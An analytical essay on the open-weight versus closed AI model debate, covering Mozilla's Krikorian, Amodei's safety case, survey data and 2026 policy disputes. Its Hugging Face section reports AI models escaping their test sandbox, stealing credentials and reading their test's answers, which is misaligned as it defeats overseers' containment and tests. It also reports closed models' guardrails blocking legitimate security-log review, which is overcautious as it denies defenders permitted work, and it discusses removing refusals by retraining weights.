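His two corporate examples are weaker. He told Artifacts that Pinterest had saved $10 million in one quarter, but he gave no source, and the figure does not show how much came from owning hardware and how much from choosing cheaper models. His other example, the payments company Stripe, cut the cost of running its models by 73%, according to UC Today, a workplace technology site. Stripe did this with open models and vLLM, a free program for serving them, and needed only a third of the GPUs it had used before. Since Stripe already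 had GPUs, much of the saving probably came from using them more efficiently, and its results are weak evidence of what a company that now rents a closed model would save.

### From trying open models to relying on them

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes the survey behind Mozilla's findings on deployment. In May 2026, SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among those using open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of those using closed models. About 40% of all respondents therefore ran open models in production, and about 45% ran closed ones.

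Krikorian recalled a much bleaker result than the survey supports. He told Artifacts that about 70% of developers had tried open source AI, that only about 30% of those had reached production, and that the rest had switched to closed models.

Among the 954 professional developers surveyed, use of closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while use of open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that large companies would have overcome a lack of money or expertise, so missing tools are more likely to be what holds open models back. Only 17% of developers cited poor performance as a problem with open models, while 24% cited maintenance and 23% cited difficulty of deployment.

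But the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which complicates the argument that open models are cheaper. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security certifications and support for health-privacy rules as standard, which may also lead large companies to prefer closed models. Better tools won't remove this advantage, because a company that runs its own model has to arrange these itself and take the blame if they fail.

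### Why Krikorian thinks power is moving to the harness

Krikorian believes the software around the model, called the harness, is also where AI companies will gain the most control over their customers. He told Hendrix that a good harness makes the same model 10 to 20% better at coding. He named no study, and it isn't clear whether he meant percentages or percentage points. If a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks, a 20% improvement brings it to 60 and a 20-point improvement brings it to 70. Mozilla's bug-testing harness for Firefox makes a large effect plausible, although the models had also improved by then.

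A performance gain does not by itself give anyone market power. Krikorian also told Hendrix that smaller companies with less capital can build good harnesses, which should make the business hard to monopolise. His argument is stronger about what a harness accumulates over time, such as the user's history, permissions and connections to other services. In his July essay he compares this to farmers who bought their tractors outright, then found that the manufacturer controlled the software needed to repair them. Similarly, a company could own its model's weights but be unable to leave the harness it runs them in.

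The comparison exaggerates the problem for the model, since the owner of the weights can load them into another harness, while a farmer can't easily put another company's software in a tractor. It fits the stored history and connections better, because those are harder to move.

Krikorian recommends that developers build on open harnesses, keep agent memory in a format they can move, and choose open models from several countries instead of always taking the cheapest. He also advises them to "keep a second model warm", meaning that a company using a closed model should have an open one connected, tested and ready to take over. This takes continuing work, because the company has to retest the second model whenever its product changes. Half of the developers SlashData surveyed already use both open and closed models, though the survey doesn't show how many could replace one with the other.

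### Sovereignty and Chinese models

Krikorian applied his argument to countries in two essays around the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *From UPI to AI*, whose title refers to India's shared digital payments system, argues that sovereignty becomes practical once open models match closed ones at a sixth of the cost. In *AI sovereignty won't come from renting Big Tech's models*, he adds that sovereignty does not mean working alone, and warns that countries that wait to invest in open AI won't get to choose later. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, takes a similar view. It argues that India may not be able to build every part of AI at home, and favours open source and wide adoption.

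Krikorian's introduction to the September report gives the best examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. These groups control much more than a government does when it downloads Qwen and adapts it.

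Most of the popular open models are Chinese, including seven of the eight in OpenRouter's top ten in August. Krikorian told Artifacts that he considers this a concentration risk, and that he sees the same risk in the main closed providers all being American.

Washington's order cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening, whereas a country running Kimi would fall behind only gradually if Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing new versions. If the task length that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, the gap would grow to about four and a half times its starting size after a year without updates. If another supplier existed, the country would have time to find it.

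Krikorian suggests several ways to fund open models. Governments could pay for them, though he thinks governments are slow. A hardware company such as Samsung could support an open model to make its devices more attractive. The entrepreneur Mira Murati's company has released an open model, Inkling, and plans to earn its money from the infrastructure that runs it. Mozilla has also begun to widen its choice of suppliers. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) describes a September agreement that made a model from the French open-weight company Mistral one of the options in Firefox's AI panel.

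Developers who follow his advice to choose models from several countries would each pay more for a benefit that mostly goes to everyone else. Governments are better able to bear that cost. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. It concludes that this could work only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on common standards for buying and deploying AI to pool their purchasing power.

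## July 2026 onwards: Krikorian's answer to the safety case for closed models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and this matters more as the models improve. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised this objection before the US Senate on 25 July 2023. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off customers who misuse it, and change which requests it answers. It loses these controls over a model once it publishes the weights. According to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Amodei thought the open models then available carried "relatively limited" risks, but that larger ones were heading down "a very dangerous path". He expected serious biological risks within two or three years. He also challenged supporters of open release to find guardrails that users could not easily get around.

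A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply, using far less computing power than the original training took. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal described a group that had altered Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent. In an open letter in July 2026, supporters of open weights conceded that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse".

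Amodei restated his position on 27 July 2026 in a post on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. His second concern is misuse and models that don't behave as their developers intended. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

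Biology is his strongest example. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. A model that helped attackers and defenders equally could therefore still leave people much less safe.

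Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If its developer isn't allowed to release it, he is in effect proposing a ban on open models above some level of capability. Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's support for harmless open models may soon exclude the most capable ones. Amodei also admits that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree to them.

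### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could write attack code. It had reduced their usual refusals and turned off some of its monitoring. According to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the models found an unknown flaw in the only program that connected their test environment to the internet. On 11 July they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face by uploading a dataset rigged to run commands. They stole credentials, reached a production database and read the answers to their test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and learned only afterwards that the intruder had come from OpenAI.

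Hugging Face's staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent it to closed models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

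Andrew Ng, who writes The Batch's opening letter, had a similar problem when his team asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to check its own open source program for security flaws. Neither company's models completed a full review, and the team turned to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

These cases support Krikorian's view that defenders need models no supplier can restrict. They don't show that closed providers should remove their guardrails, a point Hugging Face also made. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access. That access could meet much of the same need, but only for defenders who join before an attack and are willing to send OpenAI their logs.

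The break-in also showed that keeping weights private doesn't keep a model contained. antirez, who created the Redis database, argues in a reply to Amodei that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, during testing. He adds that a single employee could leak a closed model's weights. But OpenAI's models did this damage with their refusals reduced, and anyone could reduce the refusals of an equally capable open-weight model. A closed model also leaves a company to hold responsible. Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI.

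Krikorian told Artifacts that an event like this was "inevitable". He said the internet needs better ways to identify agents and decide what they may do. These controls would help trace an attack, but a permission system offers less protection against an intruder with stolen credentials.

### The campaign against a ban

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 that month turned the argument into a dispute about policy. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built the model by distillation, training it on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable 5. One researcher doubted this because Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks. The administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

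On 24 July, Mozilla, Microsoft, Meta and others signed the open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many independent teams can examine an open one. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend but Anthropic did not. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He said testing should settle both questions.

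Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Mozilla. Its members plan to use open tools to find, fix and disclose software flaws, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. HotHardware reported that Microsoft contributed a harness that finds bugs and proves which ones attackers could exploit. In April, Krikorian had wanted similar help for volunteer maintainers.

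The White House chose not to restrict open models. On 4 August, officials told the leading AI companies that a new voluntary testing programme would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, according to the Chinese state news report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026). Chinese open-weight models were also exempt, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026). Officials could ask to review open models later if their abilities increased sharply. By mid-October there was still no general ban, although *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures such as limits on government purchases.

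Krikorian claimed that Washington was betting on control, but the August decision made that claim out of date four days after he published it. The decision also left the government testing models that their developers could still withdraw, while exempting models that nobody could withdraw.

### Who a recall can reach

Krikorian answered Amodei's 2023 testimony in his essay of 31 July. He argues that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, not the model, so a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Most of the companies that publish the strongest open weights are also outside Washington's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

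But some attackers are customers. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's misuse data by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes attackers who used Anthropic's models. Anthropic found signs that AI let people with little skill work at the level of much more skilled hackers. A provider that spots such people can cut them off. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models because nobody monitors how those models are used, and Anthropic's data would not include those cases.

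Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers using both routes. In November it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said hackers were combining widely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A provider can close the accounts a reseller depends on, forcing the attacker to find new ones, but nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, which means AI had so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

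Krikorian is right that no one in the United States can turn off Kimi K3. That doesn't settle whether the next developer with a more dangerous model should publish it, because no one can stop a model from spreading once it is released.

He also told Artifacts that a ban would not stop bad actors, and would lead many organisations to ignore open models and remain unaware of the risks until a breach. Amodei agrees that a ban on business use would not affect criminals, so this argument applies to the officials who were considering such a ban but does not address Amodei's testing proposal.

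Access to the same models doesn't put defenders on equal terms, either. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders and that attacks would probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital that lets an AI agent reconfigure its network risks shutting down its own wards, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake can try again. At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and attacks had not risen to match, but his agency reported the rise in attacks two months later.

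### Harnesses, guardrails and what the weights contain

In his July essay, Krikorian imagines two developers who download the same open model. One builds a scam-call operation and the other a phone line for nursing advice. He argues that the harness makes the difference, and that governments pay too much attention to the model.

This works well for the advice line. Its harness could restrict the model to approved medical guidance, keep records and pass urgent calls to a nurse, and a regulator could require all three. But the scammer also writes a harness. The attack software in the NCSC's report began as a tool for testing an organisation's defences with its permission, and criminals then adopted it. Krikorian's objection to recall applies equally to rules for harnesses, because the rules only constrain people who follow them.

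Some of the danger also comes from the weights themselves, regardless of the software around them. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that developers can't remove this danger without losing the benefit, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. He compares this to doctors, who can't learn to treat poisonings without learning how to poison.

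antirez is more hopeful about biology. He suggests that developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training text and still produce a useful model. A user could not easily put the missing knowledge back through a prompt, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. A model that never learned dangerous biology would lack it in any harness, so this kind of work comes closer than Krikorian does to meeting the challenge Amodei set in 2023.

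Krikorian relies on open guardrails, which he expects to improve faster because more people can work on them. His example is any-guardrail, an open source library from Mozilla.ai that lets a developer combine checks from several suppliers and apply them to a model's inputs and outputs. The nursing line could use one check to catch callers asking about lethal doses and another to catch invented medical advice. He offers no evidence that open guardrails improve faster than closed ones. The larger problem is that the scammer can leave the guardrails out. The library protects a well-meaning operator from its users and the model's mistakes, but Amodei is worried about operators who mean harm.

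Krikorian acknowledges one harm of this kind. He told Hendrix that whenever he argues for open models to a lawyer, the lawyer brings up child sexual abuse material. He answers with the benefits of openness and transparency, and calls the matter a "gray zone" that people still need to work through. Those benefits do little to address this harm. Opening a browser's code can help more people repair it, but wider access to an image generator doesn't help a child whose picture someone has altered. The issue of Artifacts that carried his August interview also linked to a finding that Hugging Face hosted tools that undressed women in images and, in 6.7% of prompts, children, without any jailbreak. Hugging Face can delete such tools from its site but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them.

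### Who gains from each argument

Krikorian writes that "the loudest safety arguments" arrived around the time models became cheap enough for competition to shift to the software around them. He says the timing shows where the incentives point, not that there is a conspiracy. His chronology weakens the point, because he dates the dispute to Amodei's testimony in 2023, long before Kimi K3 threatened competitors' prices.

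Supporters of openness also have interests. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face makes money from a platform for sharing models, and academics such as Artzi need open models for their research. Mozilla.ai builds tools for developers who want to switch between models. Artzi still considers the safety concerns valid, and compares the choice between open and closed models to leaving a pistol on a table or locking it in a cabinet.

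### Where to draw the line

Alexander takes a position between Krikorian and Amodei. He values open weights because they let people own their AI, but he doubts they can last. He would wait for the first serious harm before restricting them.

| | Krikorian | Amodei | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A few companies control the AI everyone depends on | An authoritarian government gains the most powerful AI; misuse comes second | Superintelligent AI takes over; misuse is more likely to give warning |
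| Who should be able to stop a model | Owners control their own copies; governments may restrict closed models under published rules, with a right of appeal | Developers, with governments requiring tests before release | Governments, once a serious harm has occurred |
| Capability that should bar release | None named | Dangerous capabilities found by testing, with no exact level given | None yet, though he expects a ban eventually |

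Alexander argues for waiting because he expects harm to grow gradually. If criminals use open models for hacking, he thinks the damage might reach billions of dollars, and governments would then act. Most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first. He admits that attempts are so rare that AI could go from the first level to the second between one attempt and the next. Even if a government banned new releases after the first attack, the model used in it would still be on people's computers.

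He worries less that open models will escape human control, because closed models should reach any dangerous level of capability about six months earlier, giving people time to prepare. But Hugging Face's November review put the lag at two to five months, and Amodei thinks defending against an engineered virus would take years.

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A developer could not shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. If Congress passed the bill and applied it to open weights, the law could in effect ban them from releasing the weights of these models.

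In his June interview with Hendrix, his July essay and his August interview with Artifacts, Krikorian did not say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. He also did not discuss biological weapons or the possibility of AI permanently escaping human control. He came closest to setting a threshold when he distinguished a closed frontier from open everyday systems, but in the Hendrix interview he based that distinction on the capital and resources the work needs rather than how dangerous the model is. Open models are only months behind, so a capability that only a closed laboratory can afford this year could be free to download next year.
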